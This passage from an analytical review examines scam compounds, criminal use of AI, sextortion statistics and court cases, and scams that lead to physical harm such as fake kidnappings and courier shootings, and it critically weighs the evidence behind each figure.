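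The commission's running total of people sent home fell from 58,266 to 23,760 in two months, so the two figures cannot both count the same thing. The commission may have changed its definition, for example by leaving out people who bought their own tickets. China says that it alone has repatriated more than 20,000 workers linked to scam centres. The government says it acted against 972 sites, but the monitoring group CyberScamMonitor had confirmed at least 182 scam locations in Cambodia and had evidence of roughly 300. The official tally may include apartments and small offices. CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) reports that the government has not published a full list of the sites, so outsiders can't check.

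If Cambodia had 100,000 scam workers, about 42,000 to 76,000 of them would be unaccounted for, depending on which deportation figure is used. Some went home on their own, others may have moved to sites elsewhere, and hundreds remain stranded in Cambodia. Former workers told the AP that police harassed them and that they slept in the streets because the government had banned people from housing them. The information minister said officials screen everyone to separate victims from perpetrators, but gave no evidence. Li Ling of the Eos Collective, a group that investigates trafficking, said she had seen no adequate effort to do so.

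There are signs that captivity in Cambodia has declined. Michael Brosowski, who founded the anti-trafficking group Blue Dragon Children's Foundation, said calls from trafficked people there have fallen drastically but not stopped. Reports to the South Korean embassy of kidnapped or detained Koreans also fell steeply. Mark Taylor, a former head of an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, disputes the government's claim of eradication and says that significant operations continue and still recruit foreigners.

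Even if every scam compound in Cambodia closed, the industry could continue elsewhere. INTERPOL reports new scam centres in West Africa, Central America, the Middle East and North Africa, and the Pacific. A speaker in the University of Melbourne's *ETA Episode 169 transcript* names Palau, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste as places with traces of similar sites, and warns against assuming that all online scams come from compounds. UNODC judged in July 2026 that Southeast Asian scam gangs were outpacing crackdowns, according to AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026). Smaller sites, such as rented flats, are harder to find by satellite, and workers held in them are no safer than those in walled compounds.

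### What insiders reported about AI

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, including 30 senior people such as compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one Myanmar operation that interviewees described, 87% of the staff, or roughly 260 people, handled contact and trust-building, working from detailed playbooks. The remaining 40 or so ran the financial extraction, the laundering and the technology. The paper's summary applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure describes only this operation.

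Of the 34 insiders who described daily AI use, at least three-quarters mentioned help with writing and translation, and at least three-quarters mentioned face-swapping. Syndicates feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so they told workers to avoid Chinese models. Fewer than 35% described trials in which AI did more of the work, for example by letting one worker reply to several victims at once.

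These answers show that AI helps captive workers do their jobs. A worker who speaks no Portuguese can now write to Brazilians, so managers can use the same worker to scam more people. According to trafficked workers cited by INTERPOL, managers tell them to switch to sextortion when an investment scam fails.

### Whether AI will replace captive workers

Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate. Software doesn't need dormitories or guards, is harder to raid, and can hold many conversations at once in many languages. It may also win trust better than people do, as it did in the researchers' small trial. If syndicates replaced most of the 87%, they would have reason to traffic far fewer people.

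The insiders' reason why this had not happened, that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, dates from before most of the Cambodian raids. The comparison can be written out. A syndicate that cares only about money will keep a captive as long as

w + g − r < a

where w is the cost of feeding, housing and paying the worker, g is the cost of recruiting and guarding them, including bribes and expected losses from raids, r is what the syndicate takes from the worker and the family in fees and ransom, and a is the cost of an AI system that could hold the same conversations.

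Cheaper models lower a, and raids raise g, so both push towards automation. But ransom gives syndicates a reason to hold captives however cheap AI becomes, because a captive whose family pays $30,000 can be profitable without ever sending a message. Captives also supply things that a chatbot cannot, such as bank accounts for moving stolen money. Some syndicates might therefore automate the conversations and keep kidnapping people.

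The formula also assumes a fixed number of conversations. If AI lets one worker handle twice as many victims, a syndicate could hold half as many workers, or keep them all and defraud twice as many people. Keeping them all is attractive as long as there are more people to defraud.

Some conditions have changed since the insiders spoke. Gressel and colleagues noted that the price of using models was already falling, but they gave no figures for the cost of AI or of workers, so the point at which AI becomes cheaper is unknown. INTERPOL reported in March 2026 that criminal marketplaces sell AI chatbots for grooming victims, alongside fake trading platforms and money laundering. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), a review by the UN's crime and justice research institute, likewise describes syndicates that increasingly act as service providers to other criminals. A small group could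 buy such tools and run a scam without a compound. The sale of these chatbots does not show whether compounds have bought them to replace workers.

If AI were replacing captives on a large scale, the number of people trafficked should fall while the money stolen held steady or grew. UNODC estimates that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, up from an estimated $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. OHCHR describes the 2023 figure as covering only East and Southeast Asia, so the wider area may account for part of the increase.

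On balance, AI seems so far to have made captive workers more productive without making them unnecessary. In July 2026, well over a year after the insiders described daily use of AI, the UN migration agency reported a dramatic increase in the number of people forced to work in the compounds. Better detection could explain some of that rise, and automation as well as raids could have contributed to the decline in Cambodia. A firmer conclusion would require headcounts from the same operations before and after they adopted AI, and a record of what happened to the people they no longer needed. A syndicate that stops needing a worker may let them go, but it may also demand a ransom or sell them to another compound.

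## Surveys and court files on sextortion

INTERPOL reports a switch to sextortion in scam compounds, so a target who sees through a fake investment may still face threats over intimate images. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026) reports that the nonprofit International Justice Mission has traced reports of child sextortion to compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. But most of the research concerns blackmailers outside the compounds, such as students in Lagos or the victim's own boyfriend.

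### Blackmail for money and blackmail for sex or control

Distant strangers usually commit sextortion for money. In a typical case, someone posing as a young woman persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture, then threatens to show it to his family and friends unless he pays. *Testimony of Lauren Coffren* (Coffren, 2025), given to a US Senate committee on behalf of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the country's tipline for child sexual exploitation, describes this pattern. The blackmailers mostly target boys aged 14 to 17, and the crime can be over within hours. A blackmailer on another continent has no reason to meet the victim, so when this kind of sextortion leads to physical harm, it is usually because the victim, in fear or despair, harms himself.

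Blackmailers who want sex, more images or power over the victim are more often partners, former partners, acquaintances or adults who have groomed a child online. *Sextortion* (Ray and Henry, 2024), a review of the research, describes abusers who threaten to publish images to stop a partner from leaving or taking custody of the children. Such a blackmailer may live nearby and know the victim's address, so the threats can lead to rape, stalking or assault.

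Some cases don't fit this division. According to the Justice Department's *Canadian Sentenced in D.C. to 33 Years in Sextortion Scheme* (2026), Ramanan Pathmanathan, a 40-year-old from Toronto, targeted more than 145 children in the United States. A US judge sentenced him to 33 years in prison for producing child pornography and for coercing and enticing a minor. He was a distant stranger, but he was convicted of sexual offences rather than of extorting money.

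### What victims report in surveys

Ray and Henry searched four research databases in August 2023 and found 24 empirical studies of sextortion. Sixteen were surveys, with samples from 630 to more than 21,000 people. Eight of the 24 measured how common sextortion is, and their estimates of the share of people who had been victims ranged from 2.6% to 5.0% for young people and from 4.0% to 18.7% for adults.

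Much of that spread probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions. The highest figure is from a survey of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which counted anyone who had received a threat to share a nude or sexual image of them. That may include angry threats with no demand attached. Adults have also had more years to become victims, and some were reporting childhood incidents.

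For one survey, the review gives a full breakdown of what blackmailers wanted:

| Demand | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| More sexual images | 51% |
| Staying in or returning to the relationship | 42% |
| Meeting offline for sex | 26% |
| Sexual activity online | 24% |
| Money | 9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some victims faced several demands. The 26% who were told to meet for sex are the closest this literature comes to a measure of in-person contact, but the review doesn't report how many went to the meeting or how many the blackmailer then assaulted.

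Blackmailers who already see the victim in person may not need to arrange a meeting. In a US survey of about 1,630 sextortion victims aged 18 to 25, 59% knew the blackmailer in person. Current or former partners accounted for about 35% of all cases, and people the victim had met only online accounted for 41%. In one study, about a third of victims said the blackmailer had threatened them with physical assault, and some studies also recorded stalking.

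These figures predate the rise in blackmail for money and come from samples with few men. In the review's three large surveys of victims, all American, between 83% and 91% of respondents were women or girls. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection analysed 478 posts on a Reddit forum for sextortion victims and found that 98% of the writers were male and that the blackmailers nearly always wanted money. The surveys and the forum seem to have reached different victims, and neither can show how common blackmail for money is today compared with the other kind of sextortion.

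In more recent school surveys by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University, nearly 15% of US pupils in middle and high school reported having been sextorted, three times the share of a decade earlier, according to FRONTLINE. A handout from NCJTC, a US centre that trains police and child-protection staff, cites a survey in which one in five teenagers reported some experience of sextortion.

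The researchers at the two universities also found that sextorted teenagers were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the blackmail caused the attempts. Some blackmailers seek out children who are already depressed or isolated, and Ray and Henry note that researchers don't yet know whether poor mental health came before the sextortion. Two Spanish surveys looked at mental health. One linked sextortion to depression and anxiety, and the other, of 1,779 adolescents, found no significant effect. At the rates that youth surveys report, a sample of that size would include only about 46 to 89 victims, too few to rule out a serious effect.

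### What happens after victims comply

Giving in seldom ends the blackmail. In the Canadian forum study, blackmailers demanded more money from 93% of the victims who paid. Other studies found that victims who complied faced demands for more images and sometimes for sexual intercourse. One boy in Canada sent $500 to Ayomide, a Nigerian student whom FRONTLINE and the Associated Press later interviewed in Lagos. When the boy asked whether they were done, Ayomide told him it wasn't that simple.

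Refusing carries a risk too. Blackmailers shared the images as threatened in about half of the incidents in one survey of people aged 18 to 25, in 40% of cases in an interview study and in about a quarter of cases in a survey of boys and girls. The review does not compare victims who paid with victims who refused, so these figures can't show whether paying lowers the chance of exposure.

Only 13% to 18% of victims went to the police in the studies that measured this. In one survey a third told nobody, and many of those who spoke to the police reported blame or dismissive remarks.

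### A study of 111 federal cases

Court files describe offenders in more detail than surveys can. Wang and Pei (2026), in *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data*, searched US Justice Department press releases for the word "sextortion", screened 1,152 results and kept 111 people whose cases involved a digital threat to distribute sexual images unless the victim complied. They then looked up the court documents, and two coders recorded 17 features of each case, such as whether the offender demanded money, used hacking tools or asked to meet the victim.

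Wang and Pei condensed these features into five dimensions, which kept about 62% of the variation between cases. They then used K-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They tried two through ten groups and kept four, which gave the clearest separation.

| Offender type | Offenders | Average number of victims | Asked to meet a victim | Cases with a victim's death |
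|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult victims, mainly for money | 10 | 23 | 1 | 2 |
| Child victims, mainly for sexual images | 87 | 41 | 21 | 0 |
| Child victims, with hacking and harassment | 4 | 62 | 0 | 3 |
| Adult victims, with hacking and mixed demands | 10 | 85 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 111 offenders, 25 (23%) asked to meet a victim in person. A similar share of surveyed victims (26%) reported a demand to meet for sex, but the samples are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

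Wang and Pei's data don't establish their claim that the fourth type escalates from online coercion to in-person exploitation. The data show whether an offender asked for a meeting, but not whether one took place or whether the offender assaulted anyone. Three of the ten offenders of the fourth type asked to meet (95% confidence interval about 11% to 60%), a rate barely higher than the 21 in 87 among people who blackmailed children for images. That group made most of the requests to meet.

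The paper is also inconsistent about deaths. Its text attributes one death to the fourth type but elsewhere says that only the third type's coercion ended in death. The table above follows the paper's difference scores, which give each type's rate minus the rate for the whole sample. The only distribution that fits these scores is three deaths in the third type, two in the first and none in the other two.

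The third type is the deadliest, but it contains only four offenders, so one more case could change its profile. Wang and Pei compare them to sadistic offenders and mention the 764 network, which coerces children into self-harm. But in the coding, all four demanded money, three received it, and only one made a sexual demand, so they look more like the people who blackmail teenage boys for cash.

The sample also leaves out most of the blackmailers whom surveys find. The average number of victims per offender ranged from 23 to 85 across the four types, whereas someone who blackmails a former girlfriend usually has one. Wang and Pei acknowledge that federal cases probably overrepresent severe crimes and that their search may have missed sextortion within abusive relationships. Prosecutors often charge such cases under other laws or in state courts.

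### Reports to NCMEC and the FBI

The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025. NCMEC, which covers only children, received more than 80,000 reports that year, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 50,000 of those concerned financial sextortion, or about 137 a day, NCMEC (2026) announced in June. The two organisations' totals can't be added together, because a family may report the same case to both.

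Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC rose from more than 36,000 in 2024 to more than 50,000 in 2025, and the center had already received more than 40,000 in 2026 by August, according to FRONTLINE. Part of the growth from 2024 to 2025 may be due to the REPORT Act, which since May 2024 has required online platforms to report the enticement of children, including sextortion. The Act explains less of the rise in 2026 because it was in force throughout both 2025 and 2026.

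NCMEC is one of the few organisations that count in-person steps by offenders. Its 2025 data include more than 800 reports in which an offender travelled to meet a child. These are a tiny share of the 1.4 million reports of online enticement, but platforms submit most of them and can see users' messages but not their travel. NCMEC does not say how many of the 800 cases began with blackmail or how many of the children were assaulted.

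### Deaths by suicide

NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have died by suicide after financial sextortion. Coffren dated these deaths from 2021 onwards and said there were probably more that nobody had linked to the crime. An earlier FBI count found at least 20 suicides connected to financial sextortion between October 2021 and March 2023. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst cited by FRONTLINE, has counted more than 60 deaths of under-18s worldwide since the end of 2021. The three counts cover different places and periods, and many of the same boys probably appear in more than one. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

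Investigators establish the link case by case, often because the death came soon after the blackmail. Riley Basford, a 15-year-old from New York State, died on 30 March 2021, hours after someone posing as a woman began blackmailing him. Braden Markus, a 15-year-old from Ohio, died within hours of similar threats that October. Ryan Last, a 17-year-old from California, paid $150 to keep his images private before his death. Courts in Côte d'Ivoire have sentenced nine men over these three cases to between 10 and 20 years in prison, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026).

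Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old from Michigan, died in March 2022. The US Justice Department says he died as a result of a sextortion scheme run by Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, two brothers in Lagos. The brothers bought hacked social media accounts, posed as young women and researched where their victims lived and studied. They blackmailed more than 100 people, at least 11 of them minors. Both pleaded guilty to conspiracy to sexually exploit minors, and a US court sentenced each to 210 months in prison, according to the department's *Nigerian Brothers Sentenced in Sextortion Scheme that Resulted in Death of Teen*. Because they pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what caused DeMay's death.

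Coffren reports that most children victimised by financial sextortion had no known mental health condition and had not previously thought about suicide. This is consistent with her organisation's description of boys with wide social circles, many of them athletes. It strengthens the case that the blackmail was decisive, because the usual alternative explanations, mental illness and earlier suicidal thoughts, appear to be absent. However, an undiagnosed condition would not show up, and families and police tend to reconstruct a suicide's causes after the death. In some of the chats that platforms sent to NCMEC, children told the blackmailer that they meant to kill themselves and the demands continued. These messages are the most direct evidence that the threats and the suicidal crisis were connected.

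A rate can't be calculated from any of these counts, because NCMEC counts only American deaths but receives reports from children around the world, and most victims don't report.

### Groups that coerce children into self-harm

Some groups use sexual images to make children hurt themselves or others. NCMEC calls this sadistic online exploitation and received more than 3,000 reports of it in 2025, up over 125% from the year before. It attributes most of the increase to better reporting by platforms. Coffren told the Senate that offenders have forced children to injure themselves, abuse younger siblings, harm animals and attempt suicide. Offenders often threaten to kill the child's family or publish private information if the child disobeys.

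The victims differ from those of financial sextortion. In the reports NCMEC reviewed, 84% were girls. Most were aged 14 to 17, but about a quarter were younger. Offenders often choose children who are isolated, depressed or already harming themselves. About a quarter of the offenders were minors too.

The best-known network is 764, which a 15-year-old in Texas founded. Prasan Nepal, a 21-year-old from North Carolina, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to commit sexual exploitation of a child, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026). Court documents describe him as a leader who worked through encrypted platforms from about 2021 to 2025. Recruits had to produce abusive material to join, and those who complied gained status. FBI Director Kash Patel said arrests related to 764 had risen by nearly 500%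 in the previous year. The increase reflects greater police activity, so it can't be used to measure how fast the network has grown.

Money plays little part in these cases, so they fall outside the definition of a scam. They matter here because the offender can cause severe injury remotely, using the same tools of false friendship, threats and intimate images. Measures aimed at payments, such as blocking transfers, would miss some of the most violent cases.

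### Blackmail with fabricated images

In ordinary financial sextortion, the offender has to contact the victim, win some trust and obtain a picture before making a threat. With an AI image generator, the offender can turn a photograph from a child's social media profile into a fake nude and open the conversation with the threat. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025), Fallon McNulty of NCMEC said that children who had never spoken to a scammer or sent a photo had received such images. The scammers tell them that nobody will believe the picture is fake.

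The number of people blackmailed in this way is unknown. The closest count comes from Coffren, who said that members of the public sent NCMEC 75 reports of generative AI being used in financial sextortion in the first half of 2025. That is about 0.3% of the 23,593 financial sextortion reports NCMEC received in those six months. The true share must be higher, because the total also includes reports from platforms, which are not counted in the 75.

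Victims are unusually well placed to recognise fabricated nude images. A child who has never taken a nude picture knows at once that the image is false, whereas someone who hears a cloned voice may never realise it was fake. NCMEC's count may therefore include most fabricated-image cases among families who report. It would miss cases in which AI wrote the messages or produced the photographs of the supposed girlfriend.

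NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI in 2025. This much larger figure is often cited in discussions of AI and child abuse, but it isn't a count of sextortion cases. More than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon and concerned suspected abuse material in AI training data. More than 182,000 involved offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC does not say how many of those offenders blackmailed anyone.

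Blackmailers who can fabricate nude images can target anyone with a public photograph. This weakens the standard advice to children never to send a nude image. The effect on each victim's risk of harm is harder to predict. A child who never sent an image may find it easier to tell a parent, and that could end the isolation blackmailers rely on. But a fake image can be enough if classmates and relatives might believe it. Coffren's testimony cites a May 2025 CBS News report about a teenager who died after someone blackmailed him with AI-generated nudes.

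Criminals bluffed about having compromising material before image generators existed. One study in Ray and Henry's review examined more than 4.3 million spam emails, many from senders who claimed to have compromising recordings of the recipient, and estimated that the spammers had earned about $1.3 million in Bitcoin over 11 months. AI is therefore responsible for only part of this kind of blackmail. It adds a picture with the victim's face, which is much harder to dismiss than a mass email. Comparing victims threatened with real images, fabricated images and no image would show how much the picture affects their distress and how often they seek help.

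### Cases that reach neither surveys nor courts

Surveys can't include people who died, and they depend on victims being willing to describe something humiliating. Most of the surveys in Ray and Henry's review had only one or a few questions about sextortion because they covered many kinds of online abuse. The review includes only studies published in English by 2023, the year NCMEC began tracking generative AI, so it has little information on fabricated images.

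Platforms can report only the crimes they can see, and blackmailers often move quickly to encrypted apps, where the company can't read the messages. Meta, which files more reports to NCMEC than any other company, finished making Facebook Messenger encrypted by default in 2024. NCMEC says the spread of encryption contributed to a 19% fall in its total reports that year, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). A fall in reports could therefore mean that more of the crime is going undetected.

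Even reported cases may never produce a court file. In June 2026, Tennessee's state investigation bureau said its four agents for these crimes were trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims (TBI 2026). Other offenders are tried abroad, where American researchers are unlikely to look. Côte d'Ivoire does not extradite its citizens, so the men convicted over the deaths of Basford, Markus and Last were not sentenced in US federal court. A study built on US federal files, like Wang and Pei's, can miss some of the clearest cases in which blackmail ended in death.

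Adult deaths are the least documented. NCMEC counts children, Raffile's figure stops at age 18, and the FBI's annual tables do not record deaths. No public body appears to keep a running count of adult deaths. In testimony, Coffren mentioned a Nigerian man who received six years in prison in 2025 for cyberstalking and other crimes connected to the sexual extortion and death of a young man in Pennsylvania.

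## Case reports of victims met, visited or isolated by scammers

Blackmailers who work from abroad seldom meet their victims, but some other scams depend on a journey, a home visit or the victim's disappearance. No agency counts these cases together. Except for cases in which job offers bring people to scam compounds, the evidence comes from court verdicts, embassy alerts, police statements and news stories, most about one person or a few. Only a minority of these sources mention AI, and its use is usually only suspected.

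### Romance scams that end in a journey

Drug traffickers who court people online want them to travel, whereas romance-baiting workers avoid meetings. Maria Exposto, an Australian grandmother, flew to Shanghai in 2014 to meet a man who claimed online to be a US soldier. He never appeared. A stranger gave her a backpack to take home, and customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found more than a kilogram of methamphetamine in it. A Malaysian trial judge accepted that she had not known about the drugs and acquitted her. An appeal court reversed the acquittal in 2018 and sentenced her to death. Malaysia's highest court freed her in November 2019, nearly five years after her arrest.

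In this kind of case, the main physical danger comes from the police and the courts. Traffickers benefit when a courier has no criminal record and believes their story, but once officers open the bag, that story sounds like an excuse. AI played no part in Exposto's case, which predates language models that could hold a conversation, but human writers could already persuade someone to fly to another continent for a man who did not exist.

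### Kidnappings and robberies arranged through dating apps

Other criminals send a real person to the date. The U.S. Consulate General Guadalajara's *Security Alert* (2025), issued on 2 June, confirmed several reports of Americans kidnapped by dating-app contacts around Puerto Vallarta and Nuevo Nayarit, on Mexico's Pacific coast. In some cases the kidnappers extorted large sums from the victims and their relatives in the United States. The alert doesn't specify how many cases there were, or whether the victims had travelled for the date or were already there on holiday.

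The governor of Jalisco, Pablo Lemus, objected to the alert. He said the incident in his state involved foreigners who had used a dating app to hire prostitutes, according to Mexico News Daily's *Be careful with dating apps, US Embassy warns after kidnappings* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate, because he was describing one incident and the consulate had several reports from two states. Even in his version, the kidnappers found their victims through the app.

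Eight US citizens died in suspicious circumstances in Medellín, Colombia, in the last two months of 2023, according to a US embassy warning described in *Lured by Dates, Tourists in Colombia Can Face Drugging, Robbery, and Assault* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The deaths involved suspected homicide or an overdose of a drug the victim had not chosen to take. Several involved dating apps, though the deaths did not appear to be directly linked to each other.

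Meeting in a public place, the usual safety advice, protects people only until they leave and may not protect them from being drugged. The Guadalajara consulate told travellers to meet only in public places, but according to the embassy, criminals in Colombia themselves arranged to meet victims in hotels, restaurants and bars, and later assaulted and robbed them.

Neither warning mentions AI. Criminals have little need for it in these crimes because someone has to meet the target in person and look enough like the profile for the target to stay.

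### Couriers at the victim's door

In a courier scam, a stranger comes to the victim. Gold-courier scams made up only about 0.07% of the complaints the FBI received in 2025, roughly two a day, but accounted for $311.8 million, or 1.5%, of all reported losses. The FBI associates couriers with tech support scams and with criminals who impersonate officials. People aged 60 and over suffered about half the losses in each category, so many of the people couriers visit are probably old.

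Only 1.2% of tech support complaints and 0.8% of government impersonation complaints mention AI, and the FBI does not say how many courier complaints do.

Most couriers presumably take the package and leave, but the shooting of Lo-Letha Toland-Hall in Ohio shows that a courier can be killed when callers have already terrified the person who opens the door. CBS News' *Uber driver shot and killed by 81-year-old Ohio man* reported that, soon after the shooting, the county sheriff's office said both she and William Brock, who shot her, appeared to have received scam calls. Brock called 911, and police found him bleeding from an injury to his head and ear. Toland-Hall died in hospital in Dayton.

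Brock was right that the people threatening him had sent her, but there is no evidence that she knew about the scam. The scammers had told each of them a different story, and neither could check what the other had heard.

The jury convicted Brock on 14 January 2026, after a three-day trial, of three counts of murder and one count each of felonious assault and kidnapping, according to Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026). Before the sentencing, the judge received more than 80 letters asking for mercy. Brock's lawyer asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, Court TV reported. The motion depended on where Toland-Hall had been standing. Prosecutors said she had stayed outside the home. The defence argued that the attached porch counted as part of the residence, where a different standard of self-defence applies, and that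 the jury instructions had left this out. The judge sentenced Brock to 21 years to life on 2 February. The legal dispute was about how far fear excused him, not whether the scam had brought the driver to his house.

Accounts of the case describe phone calls and threats but do not mention AI. This is weak evidence that the callers did not use it, because they had not faced justice when the trial ended, according to NTD's *83-Year-Old Convicted of Killing Ohio Uber Driver*. But the scam would not have required AI, since it needed only a demand, a threat and a ride-hailing account.

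### Fake kidnappings and cloned voices

In a fake kidnapping, often called a virtual kidnapping, a caller claims to hold a relative who is actually safe and demands a ransom before the family can check. Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran from Martinez, California, received such a call on 14 May 2026. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) brought the case to a wider audience in October. Her written testimony to the US Senate, *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), describes the events in order.

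A man calling from a local number asked Del Mastro whether her daughter had panic attacks, then put a crying voice on the line that she recognised as her daughter's. He said that a drug cartel had taken the daughter, demanded $20,000 and hinted that the cartel would sell her for sex. For five and a half hours he kept the line open and listened for other voices. He sent Del Mastro, and later her husband, back and forth between shops in two towns, and they wired $5,400 to Mexico in four transfers. After about four hours, the supposed daughter spoke again briefly. The caller eventually said he had released her at a supermarket. Del Mastro couldn't find her there, so she phoned her daughter, who was at work.

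Nobody was injured, but the caller controlled where two people went for most of a day and could have sent them to a place where someone was waiting. Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who received a similar call in January 2023, feared something like this. According to Fox News, her caller may have meant to abduct her as well as take the family's money.

The first local television report on the Del Mastro case, *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026), stated the use of AI as fact, which goes further than the evidence allows. Erin West, who runs the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, explained what software can do with a few seconds of recorded speech, not what had happened on this call. Two days later, ABC News was more careful. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) noted that the police were still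 investigating. Neither report cites a recording or a forensic test.

Later records link the case to AI. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor that classifies press reports, has an AI-generated summary that lists the case as an incident caused by AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* states that the scammers "reportedly" used a cloned voice. The witness list for the Senate Aging Committee's 29 July hearing, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), describes Del Mastro as the victim of an AI-enabled scam. In her written testimony, Del Mastro never mentions AI and writes, in capitals, that the voice was her daughter's.

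The claim that the voice was cloned rests on a mother's recognition of it. A sobbing voice is hard to identify, and the caller had just asked about panic attacks, which prepared her to hear her daughter having one. An accomplice crying into the phone might have convinced her. But she heard the voice twice, and the second time it spoke sadly instead of in panic, which would be harder for a stranger to imitate. Cloning is a plausible explanation, perhaps the most likely one, but nobody has shown that it happened.

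The evidence that scammers used AI is also weak in other cases. Good Morning America wrote that DeStefano's callers had "allegedly" used AI. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) classifies a call in Florida as an AI incident because a newspaper article said that the scammers had cloned the daughter's voice. In its discussion of AI, the FBI put 2025 losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, at more than $5 million, but that figure depends on what victims believed they had heard.

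Fabrication should be easier to prove with pictures, because they stay on the victim's phone and an examiner can compare them with the originals. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) warns that criminals alter photographs from social media and send them to families as supposed proof that they hold a hostage, but it gives no count of cases.

### Students persuaded to disappear

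Some scammers make a fake kidnapping convincing by persuading the supposed hostage, often a Chinese student abroad, to hide. KERO's *FBI warns of cyber scheme that led to exchange student's disappearance* gives the FBI's account of the method. Callers tell the student that Chinese authorities are investigating the student for a financial crime and that the student must pay to avoid arrest. They then get the student to agree to round-the-clock video and audio monitoring. Sometimes they order the student to lie to friends and family to get more money, or to help defraud others.

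On 31 December 2023, police in Utah found a 17-year-old exchange student alone in a tent, about 25 miles from the house where he had been staying. He believed that his family in China was in danger and that he had to isolate himself. Fortune (2024) reported that his family had received a photograph and a ransom note and had paid $80,000. He was unhurt, but the scammers had remotely led him to camp in dangerous midwinter conditions. Scammers use the same method on adults.

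A 2026 case involving an adult is better documented. At a press conference on 3 June, Thai police described how a gang had manipulated a 21-year-old Chinese student from Hong Kong. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 reported the case in *21岁中国女留学生遭心理操控，诈骗父亲130万元* (2026). The scammers first posed as officials and had her ask her father for money by saying she needed proof of funds for her studies. He sent HK$1.4 million (about US$180,000) on 19 and 20 May, and the gang split it among proxy accounts. On 31 May she flew to Bangkok on their instructions, where she bought rope, body paint and red lipstick, staged her own abduction in a hotel room and sent the gang the pictures.

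A stranger on WeChat then told her father that kidnappers had his daughter and demanded HK$3 million. He went to the Hong Kong police, who found that she had travelled to Thailand. Surveillance footage showed no kidnapper entering her room. Thai police traced her to a second hotel, where she had checked in with a picture of a forged passport, and found her alone and uninjured. The staged kidnapping was a second attempt to get money from the family, after her father had already lost the HK$1.4 million.

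The police account describes props and does not mention AI. The gang could in principle have used an image generator to produce the pictures without sending her anywhere. But fake pictures would not have stopped the father from phoning his daughter, and one call ended the deception in California. Del Mastro's caller prevented this by keeping the parents on the line, while the gang in Thailand made the student unreachable. If convincing fakes lead more scammers to focus on the parents, fewer students may have to hide, and this kind of scam could become physically safer even as it becomes more common.

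Hong Kong offers a rare count of both the scam and the in-person step. Police there received 164 reports of scammers posing as mainland Chinese officials in the first three months of 2026, with losses of HK$289 million (about US$37 million). *Scammers posing as police dupe 42 mainland students in Hong Kong* (Lo, 2026) reports that mainland students accounted for 42 of them. The 42 reportedly include a 21-year-old who had attended anti-scam courses at her university, then travelled to Thailand and staged her own abduction. She appears to be the student whom Thai police described, who flew two months after the quarter had ended. Unless there were two nearly identical cases, the number of such cases among the 42 should be zero, rather than one (2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 13%).

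### From cases to frequency

Like the Ohio verdict, the Thai investigation shows that remote scams can lead to physical harm, but not how often they do. Estimating that requires knowing how cases become public.

If n people come to harm along a route and each case has a probability p of reaching the press or a court, the expected number of published cases is n × p. The published cases set a minimum for n, but nobody can say how far the true number lies above it without an estimate of p.

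The value of p also differs between routes. A killing on a doorstep almost always becomes public. A tourist drugged and robbed by a date may be too embarrassed to tell the police, and an unwitting drug courier usually becomes known only if customs officers open the bag. Ranking routes by the number of known cases would therefore partly rank them by visibility.

AI also affects p, because a cloned voice makes a better news story. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 fake kidnapping calls, 100 use cloned voices. If reporters cover 5% of the calls with cloned voices and 1% of the others, readers will see five cases with AI and nine without. AI will seem to account for 36% of such calls when the true share is 10%. News coverage can also understate AI's share, because a victim may never suspect that a convincing voice was cloned.

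Repeated coverage of the same case makes the record look larger than it is. Del Mastro's call appears in a local broadcast, a network report, a Fox News article, a Senate hearing and two incident databases, so a researcher who counted records instead of people would count it six times.

### The man who set out to meet a chatbot

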